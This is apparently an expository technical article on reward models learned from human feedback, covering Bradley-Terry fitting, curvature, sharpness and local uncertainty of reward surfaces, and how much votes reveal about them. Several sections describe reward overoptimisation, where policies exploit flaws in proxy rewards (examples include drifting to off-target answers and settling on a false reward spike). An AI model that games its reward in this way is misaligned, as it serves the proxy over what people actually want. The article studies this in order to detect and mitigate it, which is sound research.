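# Curvature and local uncertainty in reward models learned from human feedback

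## Reward models and the surfaces whose curvature matters

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives a numerical score to a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's reply, a generated image or a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement. Developers fit the function to human judgements and then train a second system, the policy, to produce behaviour that scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to express the goal as a function of the robot's sensors.

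The learned score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, meaning what people would judge on full consideration. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, since it supplies the signal the policy learns from. But a reward model is a fitted function and can be wrong, unlike the rules of chess, which are right by definition. How much harm its errors can do depends partly on how sharply the score rises and falls between neighbouring behaviours, and partly on how far its value at a particular behaviour can be trusted (its local uncertainty).

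### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer, and the experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time, depending on the task. For a language model, people compare two replies to the same prompt.

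Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Chess players will recognise the Elo system, in which a gap in rating points predicts the chance of a win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

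$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(\text{winner}) - r_\theta(\text{loser})\big)$$

over the comparisons. A pair that the model scores equally costs 0.69. If the model puts the winner ahead by 2 the cost is 0.13, and if it puts the loser ahead by 2 the cost is 2.13. Only differences enter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and Christiano and colleagues simply shift their rewards to have mean zero.

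There are two common ways to use the result. One is to train the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the standard objective, which (for one prompt, and with $\phi$ for the policy's parameters) is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\big[r_\theta(y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy before this training began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the reference model's. A reply whose probability has risen from 5% to 50% contributes log 10, about 2.3 nats, each time it comes up. The KL penalty therefore discourages the policy from drifting away from the kind of output that people judged.

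The other way is best-of-N selection, which draws N replies, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It leaves the policy unchanged but still shifts the distribution of outputs, by $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000.

### Distance, slope and curvature

A reward model's slope is the change in reward between two behaviours divided by the distance between them, so it is undefined until we choose how to measure that distance. KL divergence doesn't provide this measure because it compares policies, not individual behaviours. We call a set of possible behaviours, together with a chosen distance between them, a behaviour space.

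The obvious way to measure the distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) uses this distance and a second one, under which two images are close if a small change to the image generator's weights turns one into the other. The two distances can differ greatly. Moving a detailed photograph one pixel to the left is a large step in pixel distance, though nobody would notice it. A robot trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions, so anyone measuring the distance between two trajectories has to decide how large a difference in speed counts as much as a metre's difference in position.

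Distance is harder to measure for text, because one added word can reverse the meaning, as in "Take this with alcohol" and "Never take this with alcohol." Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a distance is "difficult to define" for language models, and suggest measuring it in the model's own hidden representation, where closeness might track meaning. That is reasonable, but the measured slope then depends on both the reward model and the embedding.

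Once a distance is in place the rest is calculus. Take a behaviour described by one number $x$, and let the reward be

$$r(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

which is a hill with its top at zero. The gradient is the slope, $-x$: at $x = 2$ the reward falls by about 2 for each unit of further movement to the right. The Hessian is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes, and here it is $-1$ everywhere. (With many dimensions the gradient is a vector that points in the direction of steepest ascent, and the Hessian is a matrix holding a curvature for every direction.) Reward curvature, in the strict sense, means this Hessian.

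A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the reward $r$ can change as behaviour changes. It is a number $L$ such that $|r(x) - r(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$ for every pair of behaviours $x$ and $y$. The hill satisfies the bound with $L=3$ between $x=-3$ and $x=3$, but no finite $L$ works over the whole line because the hill keeps getting steeper.

Sharpness is the largest drop in reward within a stated radius $\rho$:

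$$S_\rho(x) = r(x) - \min_{|\epsilon| \le \rho} r(x+\epsilon)$$

On this hill the worst move is always directly away from the top, and it lowers the reward by exactly $\rho|x| + \rho^2/2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, sharpness is $0.2 + 0.005 = 0.205$ at $x=2$ and 0.005 at the top, a factor of 41 difference even though the curvature is the same at both points. In general, the drop is about $\rho$ times the slope on a hillside, and about half the curvature times $\rho^2$ at a smooth peak, where the slope is zero. A high sharpness reading therefore usually means that the reward is steep there, not necessarily that it is strongly curved.

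Kim and Sim estimate the drop by taking one step of length $\rho$ down the gradient. On the toy hill, this estimate is exact everywhere except at the top, where the gradient is zero and so has no direction.

The slope and curvature of a reward depend on how distance is measured. If $x$ is measured in centimetres instead of metres, the slope becomes 100 times smaller and the curvature 10,000 times smaller. A nonlinear change of variable can remove the curvature entirely. For positive $x$, substituting $u = x^2$ turns the reward $-x^2/2$ into the straight line $-u/2$.

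### Three surfaces

RLHF contains at least three functions that one might picture as a landscape, and papers use "flat" and "sharp" for all of them.

The surface described so far is the reward over behaviour space, where the reward model is fixed and the behaviour varies. This surface is flat where neighbouring behaviours get nearly the same score.

Another surface is the preference-fitting loss as a function of the reward model's parameters $\theta$, with the comparisons held fixed. Where this loss is flat, many parameter settings explain the human choices about equally well, so the data don't determine the parameters precisely. The Hessian of this loss is the likelihood curvature, which the Laplace approximation uses to estimate uncertainty.

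The last surface is the expected reward as a function of the policy's parameters $\phi$, with the reward model held fixed. Its height is the average score of the policy's outputs. Where the surface is flat, small changes to the policy's weights barely change that average. Whether flatness is desirable depends on where it occurs. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) treats it as desirable at a maximum. In the paper's illustration, an agent has to get past two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. Standard training produces the shortest path, which runs so close to the obstacles that a slight error in the agent's actions causes a collision. Training for flat maxima produces a route with a safer margin.

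Razin and colleagues study flatness at the start of training, where it slows learning. A reward model can rank every pair of replies correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the replies the policy is likely to write, with large gaps only between replies it almost never writes. The policy then has almost no gradient to follow. They prove that, even with a perfectly accurate reward model, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the lower bound on training time tenfold.

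The notation adds to the confusion, since $\theta$ denotes the reward model's parameters in Ackermann and colleagues and the policy's parameters in Razin and colleagues. Conclusions about one landscape also do not automatically hold for another. Expected reward averages over everything the policy might do, so a narrow spike in the reward over behaviour space barely affects it until the policy begins to concentrate its outputs on the spike. If a policy's outputs barely respond to its weights, expected reward is flat with respect to those weights, however jagged the reward model is.

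### What more data would settle

Uncertainty about a reward can also be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would remove. If nobody has ever compared two poems in Welsh, the reward model's scores for Welsh poems are largely guesswork, and a few thousand comparisons would improve them. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgements themselves. If half of all people prefer a terse answer and half a chatty one, more comparisons will measure that split more precisely but won't make the next person's verdict easier to predict.

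Christiano and colleagues accounted for both rater error and the uncertainty that more labels could reduce. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make slips even when one clip is far better. This caps any predicted preference at 95%, however much data is collected. They also trained several reward models on resampled data (an ensemble) and asked people to label the pairs on which the models disagreed most, since disagreement suggested that a label would be informative. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

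The Bradley-Terry probability cannot distinguish disagreement among raters from a lack of data. A fitted model that outputs 50% for a pair may have been trained on ten thousand evenly split votes or on no relevant votes at all. Any method that relies on local uncertainty therefore needs another source for it.

### Overoptimisation

When a policy is trained hard enough on a proxy reward, the proxy tends to keep rising after the true reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model performs better on its training examples than on fresh examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy no longer matches what people wanted.

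The classic measurement is from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the true reward throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human labels, so they replaced the human with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher. On 90% of these labels they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score as they went. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted the gold score well:

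$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the benefit returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. It also has infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot be right for very small $d$, as they acknowledge. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so their curves declined more gently. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

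One prompt in the appendix by Gao and colleagues asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 replies, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 replies, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, the top choice was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results from single prompts are noisy, and the gold model clearly doesn't score riddle answers perfectly. It can show when a proxy drifts from the model that labelled its data, but not when human labels drift from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of the work.

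In their experiments, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance, although they warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Stopping early can still help a lot. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with another language model as judge, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and reached 55.5% with one. They also report that several recent developers have dropped the penalty when a fixed rule checks the answer, where omitting it is safer.

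Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to the policy leaving the region its reward model was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score yields less gold reward than the proxy score indicates, but the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy score.

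The hill from earlier makes the length example concrete. Let $x$ be the length of an answer beyond some baseline, and let the true reward be the same parabola with its top moved to 1, so that $r(x) = x - x^2/2$. Suppose people have compared only answers between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.2$, and the reward model has fitted the straight line $0.9x$. The line matches the true reward at both ends of that range and is off by 0.005 in the middle. In a comparison between the middle and either end, this error shifts the predicted preference by about an eighth of a percentage point. Reducing the sampling error to the same size would take about 160,000 votes on that pair, so no realistic dataset of comparisons this close together would reveal the curvature. A policy that follows the line passes the true optimum at 1 without any signal, and at $x = 2$ it has a proxy reward of 1.8 and a true reward of zero.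 To stop in time, it would need either the curvature or an estimate of uncertainty that grows quickly enough beyond 0.2 to outweigh the predicted gain.

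## What human comparisons reveal about the shape of the reward

With enough votes, the reward model in the length example would have learned that the reward bends. But some features of the true reward can't be learned from any number of votes, and others can be learned only if we assume something about how people choose.

### Level, scale and noise

Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons determine differences in reward but not its absolute level. This doesn't matter for a single prompt, because adding a constant doesn't change the slope or curvature. But language-model datasets normally compare replies to the same prompt, so we can add a different constant for each prompt without changing the fit. For example, a reward model could score every reply to one question 50 points above every reply to another. These comparisons therefore give no information about how the reward changes from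 one prompt to the next.

The scale of the reward is also undetermined. Suppose people choose according to

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\tau}\right)$$

where the temperature $\tau$ measures the noise in their choices. With $\tau$ near zero they nearly always pick the better behaviour, and with a very large $\tau$ they might as well toss a coin. Multiplying both $r$ and $\tau$ by ten changes none of these probabilities. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave the temperature at 1 for this reason, since rescaling the reward does the same job. What comparisons can determine is $r/\tau$, and so curvature comes only in units of human noise. The hill $-x^2/2$ judged at $\tau = 1$ and the much steeper hill $-5x^2$ judged at $\tau = 10$ produce the same votes. If a crowd with the same values became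 half as noisy, the learned surface would become twice as curved.

Removing the noise altogether makes things worse, because perfect choices reveal only how the options rank. A person who never makes mistakes on the hill $-x^2/2$ always picks the behaviour closer to zero, and would do the same if the reward were $-|x|$, which has no curvature except for a kink at the top. Knox and colleagues give an example where this matters. An agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that gives a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. Someone who compares outcomes without error ranks the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is at least 10.

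We learn curvature from how often people pick the worse behaviour, so the estimate depends on the pattern of mistakes we assume. Suppose A, B and C are equally spaced behaviours, and B's reward is 1 higher than A's while C's is 3 higher than B's. The slope then changes by 2 between the two steps. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, B beats A in 70.8% of votes instead of 73.1%, and C beats B in 90.7% instead of 95.3%. A Bradley-Terry fit that ignores the random answers gives gaps of 0.89 and 2.28, so the estimated change in slope is 1.40. This is 30% too low, and collecting more votes will not correct it.

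### Raters who differ in reliability

Real raters do not share one temperature. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each rater a reliability $s$ that multiplies the difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s(\text{rater})\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

A rater with $s = 2$ chooses as if every gap were twice as large. A rater with $s = 0$ guesses, and one with a negative $s$ tends to pick the worse reply.

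Differences in rater reliability can distort the shape of the learned reward if different people rate different things. Suppose careful programmers with reliability $s = 2$ judge coding answers and hurried volunteers with $s = 0.5$ judge poems. A reward model that doesn't account for the difference will learn a surface four times steeper for code than for poems, even if the true reward gaps are the same size. If reliability rises gradually along some direction in behaviour space, a reward that is linear in that direction will look curved.

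Liu and colleagues model reliability as a weighted sum of facts about the rater, such as age and familiarity with language models, and fit it together with the reward. Without a further restriction, the fit would have no unique solution, because doubling every reliability and halving every reward gives the same probabilities. They avoid this by fixing the weight of one term in the reliability, which sets the scale by convention. Their convergence proof also needs the reliability and reward parts of the model to interact only weakly, and they treat a rater's background as independent of the prompts and replies. That is sensible if assignments are random, but it doesn't cover the programmers and the volunteers.

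They tried the method on PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, from which they built 42,306 comparisons. Estimated reliability was 0.28 higher than the baseline group's for raters aged 55 to 64, and 0.08 lower for people who were unsure whether they had directly used a language model. Both confidence intervals exclude zero. However, these numbers may not measure reliability. The model has one reward function for everybody, so a group whose tastes differ from the majority's will look unreliable.

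Estimating reliability also uses some of the information in the votes, which widens the confidence intervals for the reward. For two film reviews with scores of 0.494 and 0.472, Liu and colleagues report a confidence interval of −1.14 to 1.18 for the difference. Their formula adds the variances of the two scores as if the errors were independent, but both scores come from the same fitted weights. When two replies are similar, most of the error should be shared and cancel in the difference, so the formula probably overstates the uncertainty about a local slope.

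### Judging regret instead of summed reward

People might also be judging something other than the reward. When raters compare short clips of an agent at work, the usual model assumes that they add up the reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people look at regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

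$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big]$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that an ideal agent would collect from that state onward. One of their illustrations has a car speeding towards a brick wall, in a clip that ends just before the crash, and another car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The doomed car has the higher summed reward because it hasn't hit anything yet. The other car has the lower regret, and Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer it.

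The same votes lead to quite different reward surfaces under the two assumptions. Suppose an agent is in a corridor and the episode ends at the far door. The true reward is flat, at −1 for a step in either direction. A step towards the door has no regret. A step away has a regret of 2, since the agent loses 1 on that step and 1 on another to undo it. If people judge by regret and the developer fits summed reward to their choices, the fitted function will score the good step 2 above the bad one, because it has learned the negative of the regret. It then has a sharp jump where the true reward is flat. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a developer who assumes regret can recover a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one.

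They also prove that the summed-reward model lacks this guarantee. Adding 2 to the reward of every step in the corridor leaves every comparison between clips of equal length unchanged, but each step now earns 1, so the best policy is never to reach the door. The added constant changes the best policy here because the agent can decide how long the task lasts, whereas it was harmless for a single reply.

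To test whether summed reward or regret better predicts people's preferences, Knox and colleagues had subjects compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had passed a comprehension check. On held-out choices, the average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of 54% and 57% for the choices people made. Regret therefore fit modestly better, on one task whose rewards the subjects had just been taught. With the larger training sets, both models led to nearly optimal driving.

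The distinction between regret and summed reward matters less for chatbots. The two predict the same choices when both clips start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete replies to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, but not if it continues.

### The cost of measuring curvature locally

The following worked calculation assumes ideal conditions, in which the choice model is exactly right and all raters have $\tau = 1$. It is not an experimental result.

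To estimate curvature at $x$, we need the reward there and at a neighbour on each side, at distance $h$. The second difference is the change between the two slopes:

$$\Delta = [r(x+h) - r(x)] - [r(x) - r(x-h)] \approx h^2\, r''(x)$$

With $n$ votes on the pair $(x+h, x)$ and $n$ on the pair $(x, x-h)$, we can estimate the second difference of the reward at $x$, which is the reward gap in the first pair minus the gap in the second. If a share $p$ of the votes on a pair favors its first option, the estimated gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with standard error $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, or about $2/\sqrt{n}$ when the votes split nearly evenly. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to $8/n$ and the second difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{8/n}$.

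On the hill $r(x) = -x^2/2$ the second difference is exactly $-h^2$. For an error half the size of this signal we need

$$\sqrt{8/n} = h^2/2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 32/h^4$$

This requires 32 votes per pair at $h = 1$ and 320,000 per pair at $h = 0.1$. The latter comes to 640,000 votes for the curvature at one point in one direction, about fifteen times the number of comparisons that Liu and colleagues took from PRISM. Estimating the slope takes far fewer votes. At $x = 1$, 400 votes comparing 0.9 with 1.1 give the same relative error.

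The fourth power favours large steps, but as steps grow, people soon agree about which behaviour is better, and further votes then add little. The table shows how many votes each pair needs at the top of the hill, using the exact standard error rather than the even-split approximation. The target is stricter, an error of 5% of the signal, because under the looser one the largest steps would need so few votes that the formula would be unreliable.

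| Step $h$ | Votes for the peak | Votes needed per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.1% | 32,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 53.1% | 51,000 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 3,400 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 480 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 910 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 9,300 |
| 5 | 99.9996% | 340,000 |

The cheapest step is about 2.2, where 92% of people choose the peak and each pair needs about 455 votes. At $h = 5$ only one vote in 268,000 goes the other way. Until someone casts that vote, the data give a lower limit for the gap and no estimate of its size. (The last two rows rest on a handful of dissenting votes each, so they are rough.)

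Where the reward slopes, choices become lopsided at smaller steps because the slope already favours one side. At $x = 2$ with a step of 1, the required number of comparisons rises from 3,400 to about 8,400 per pair. Large steps have another problem, which doesn't appear with the parabola because its curvature is the same everywhere. A second difference measures a weighted average of the curvature between $x-h$ and $x+h$. If the reward has a spike a tenth of a unit wide, comparisons one unit apart can miss it completely.

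### Assuming a quadratic peak

One way to reduce the cost is to assume a shape, so that votes from all over behaviour space bear on the same few numbers. In the ideal-point model each person has a favourite behaviour $u$ and likes others less the further they are from it:

$$r(x) = -(x-u)^\top M (x-u)$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ features and $M$ is a positive-definite matrix, which weights the features and lets them interact. The Hessian of this reward is $-2M$ everywhere, so learning $M$ is learning the curvature. Older work usually took $M$ to be the identity. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) estimates both $M$ and $u$. Its example is a shoe buyer who might want one material at $50 and a different one at $200. An identity matrix cannot represent this because it treats price and material separately.

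The estimation is easier than it looks. In the difference between two rewards the term $u^\top M u$ cancels, and with $v = -2Mu$ what remains is linear in the unknowns:

$$r(x_j) - r(x_i) = x_i^\top M x_i - x_j^\top M x_j + v^\top (x_i - x_j)$$

$M$ has $d(d+1)/2$ unknowns and $v$ has $d$, for a total of 5 with two features and 65 with ten. In simulations with 100 items and up to ten features, Xu and Davenport found that the errors in both $M$ and $u$ fell rapidly as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500. Their choices were noiseless, which would have hidden the reward's shape if they hadn't assumed it was quadratic. Even with that assumption, noiseless choices determine $M$ only up to a constant factor.

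The method also puts a peak somewhere even if the real preference has none. Xu and Davenport applied it to a university's decisions on PhD applicants, where one would expect higher scores always to be better. The fitted ideal applicant scored 162.5 out of 170 on the quantitative test and 4.68 out of 6 for writing. Xu and Davenport attribute such results to the many applicants who were rejected despite high test scores, presumably because of weaknesses that the model's five features didn't capture. A policy trained on this reward would aim for test scores below the maximum.

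In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) assume that people share $M$ and differ only in $u$, which reduces the number of measurements each person must provide. With $K$ people and $d$ features, the average falls to $d + d(d+1)/2K$ measurements per person. For ten features and 55 people, that is 11 instead of 65. They prove that noisy yes-or-no answers are enough to recover $M$, provided we know the curve that turns gaps in reward into probabilities. Their error bound has the square of that curve's smallest slope in a denominator. The logistic curve's slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.0003 at a gap of 8, where votes are nearly unanimous, so the bound becomes over 500,000 times looser when some gaps are that large.

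One test of the model used 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, described by three coordinates designed to match perceived differences. The model predicted choices clearly better with a learned $M$ than with $M$ fixed to the identity, and the learned $M$ depended mostly on lightness. So a distance can match the differences people see without matching how much they care about them. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, a shared $M$ did slightly better than individual ones, but with many more pairs the individual ones appeared to do better. This suggests that the curvature differs somewhat between people.

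Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) showed in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if each person answers $d$ or fewer questions, and the items have no special arrangement, the answers reveal nothing about $M$, even if infinitely many people share it. For example, with one feature and one question per person, we can reproduce each person's answer under any $M$ by choosing their ideal point, and every new person brings a new ideal point. PRISM supplied about 28 comparisons per rater, while the text representation that Liu and colleagues used has 2,048 dimensions. If every rater has a separate ideal reply, so few comparisons per rater cannot determine a shared curvature matrix for replies with no special arrangement.

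Wang and colleagues do find a way around this problem. If the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few directions, a few answers per person can determine $M$ within each group, and with enough suitable groups these partial results can be combined to recover all of $M$. Whether model-written replies have this structure has to be tested. Another option is to assume that everybody has the same ideal, as an ordinary reward model does. Extra raters then add no unknowns, but any real differences in taste count as noise.

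### Assuming a degree of smoothness

Gaussian-process preference learning, which Chu and Ghahramani introduced in 2005, makes a weaker assumption. It does not specify the form of the reward, only how closely the rewards of neighbouring behaviours go together. Before seeing any votes, it treats the rewards of any set of behaviours as jointly normal, often with the covariance

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

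The length scale $\ell$ sets how fast the reward may change. The rewards of two behaviours one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales. Differentiating the covariance gives a typical slope of $s/\ell$ and a typical curvature of $\sqrt{3}\,s/\ell^2$ before any data are seen. Halving the length scale therefore doubles the typical slope and quadruples the typical curvature.

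Votes then change this expectation wherever they are relevant to it. The fitted reward interpolates smoothly between nearby comparisons and returns to the prior, with its full uncertainty, several length scales away from all of them. If a policy tries $x = 2$ in the length example, the predicted reward and its uncertainty depend heavily on the length scale. With $\ell = 0.3$, the model has almost no information about an answer so far from the data. With $\ell = 10$, it extends the trend with little uncertainty. The comparisons all lie between 0 and 0.2, so they provide little evidence about which length scale is right.

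One can choose the length scale that best explains the votes, but this has the drawbacks listed in the table. If all comparisons are between behaviours a full unit apart, they provide little evidence about how the reward varies over much shorter distances. In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues used Gaussian-process preference models to learn rewards for robots, where a few features can describe a trajectory and a length scale has a fairly clear meaning.

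### Curvature from demonstrations

People can also show what they want by doing it. In inverse optimal control, a method infers the reward from demonstrations, and here curvature appears directly in the likelihood. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, assume that an expert produces a sequence of actions with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Computing that probability exactly means comparing the sequence with every other possible one. They avoid this by replacing the reward near the demonstration with its slope $g$ and Hessian $H$, which turns the distribution into a Gaussian (a Laplace approximation, here applied to the expert's actions). The log-likelihood of a demonstration becomes

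$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2} \log |{-H}| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

with $d$ now the number of action variables. Near a peak $H$ is negative definite, so the term with $g$ is a penalty for any slope left at the demonstration. The term with the determinant favours a sharply curved peak. The expert therefore only has to be near a local peak. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a roundabout route.

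Under the Gaussian, repeated demonstrations scatter around the peak with covariance $(-H)^{-1}$. If an expert's steering has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a narrow bridge and 0.5 on an open road, the inferred curvatures are 100 and 4. On the hill $-x^2/2$, about 800 demonstrations would give the curvature to within 5%, slightly fewer than the 910 comparisons needed at the best possible step. Demonstrations also don't require choosing a step, because they already spread out to the distance where differences in reward begin to matter.

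Demonstrations still measure curvature only relative to human noise, because an unsteady hand and a flat reward produce the same scatter. A single perfect demonstration has the same defect as perfect choices, since with $g = 0$ the likelihood keeps growing as the peak narrows. Levine and Koltun fit the weights of given features, or a Gaussian process over them, and derive the slope and Hessian from that fit rather than estimating a free Hessian. The approximation also fails if a demonstration lies in a valley of the current reward estimate, which they handle by adding an artificial peak and gradually removing it. Demonstrations therefore give curvature near the behaviour that experts choose, but a policy optimised for high scores may leave that region.

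### What large neural reward models do instead

A reward model built on a language model has no matrix $M$ and no length scale, and the explicit methods would be hard to apply at this size. In 2,048 dimensions, $M$ has 2,098,176 unknowns. An exact Gaussian process on the 100,000 pairs that Gao and colleagues labelled would need a covariance matrix for 200,000 replies, which takes about 320 gigabytes in double precision, although approximations can shrink this. The comparisons are also poorly suited to measuring curvature, because a typical dataset has one vote for each pair of separately written replies and no third reply between them.

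Liu and colleagues' reward model makes it fairly easy to see where the curvature comes from instead. They took a pretrained language model with 1.3 billion parameters, removed its last layer and used the remaining output, $\varphi$, as a fixed description of each prompt and reply. The reward is a weighted sum of those 2,048 numbers. Over this representation it is a flat plane with no curvature at all. If we vary some property $x$ of the reply continuously, such as the position of a robot arm in a model built the same way, the curvature is

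$$r''(x) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \varphi_i''(x)$$

Pretraining and the network's design fix every $\varphi_i''$ before anyone gives feedback, so the human votes can only determine the weights $\theta_i$ that combine these curvatures.

Developers often train the whole network on the comparisons, which lets $\varphi$ change as well. The comparisons then have more influence, but mostly over the scores of replies like those that people judged. Two networks can agree on every recorded comparison and still score the replies in between differently. A plain feed-forward network with rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) consists of finitely many linear pieces. Its curvature is zero except where the pieces meet, and its output eventually becomes linear along any straight line through its input space. Such a network could easily extend the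 straight line of the length example indefinitely. Transformers have smoother parts and need not behave this way.

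## Measuring sharpness, and whether sharp regions are wrong regions

Human votes determine little about how a neural reward model curves between the replies that people judged. But anyone who has the fitted model can query it on as many replies as they like, so measuring its sharpness takes computing time but no new votes. If sharp regions tended to be wrong, developers could use these measurements to catch errors in the reward during training.

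### Slopes, drops and sharp pairs

A made-up reward with a known fault shows what each measure catches. Let the true reward be the hill $-x^2/2$, and suppose the reward model has learned the hill plus a false spike at $x=1$, one unit high and about 0.12 wide at half its height:

$$r(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-1)^2}{2 \times 0.05^2}\right)$$

This proxy is highest on the spike, so a policy that maximises it ends up near 1 instead of at the true peak at 0.

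The simplest measure of sharpness is the norm of the reward's gradient with respect to the behaviour, which takes one backward pass through the network. On the side of the spike, at $x=0.95$, the gradient norm is 11.2, against 0.95 on the bare hill. At $x=1$ it is 1, the same as on the bare hill, because the spike is level at its top. The gradient norm therefore fails to detect the spike almost exactly where the policy settles. The curvature at $x=1$ is −401, against −1 on the bare hill, so the Hessian would reveal the spike. But a 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values, so the Hessian has about 300 billion distinct entries, and in practice one can only compute the curvature along a few chosen directions.

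The largest drop in reward within a radius $\rho$ detects the spike without a Hessian. With $\rho = 0.1$, the drop at $x=1$ is 0.97, about nine times the bare hill's 0.105, but with $\rho = 0.01$ it is only three times the bare hill's. This measure ignores rises, though, and training moves a policy toward higher reward. At $x=0.85$ the reward falls by less than 0.001 anywhere within a radius of 0.1, yet it is 0.51 higher at $x=0.95$. The one-step estimate that Kim and Sim use is wrong at this point. The reward slopes gently down to the right at 0.85, so a step of 0.1 downhill lands on the spike, and the estimated drop is −0.51.

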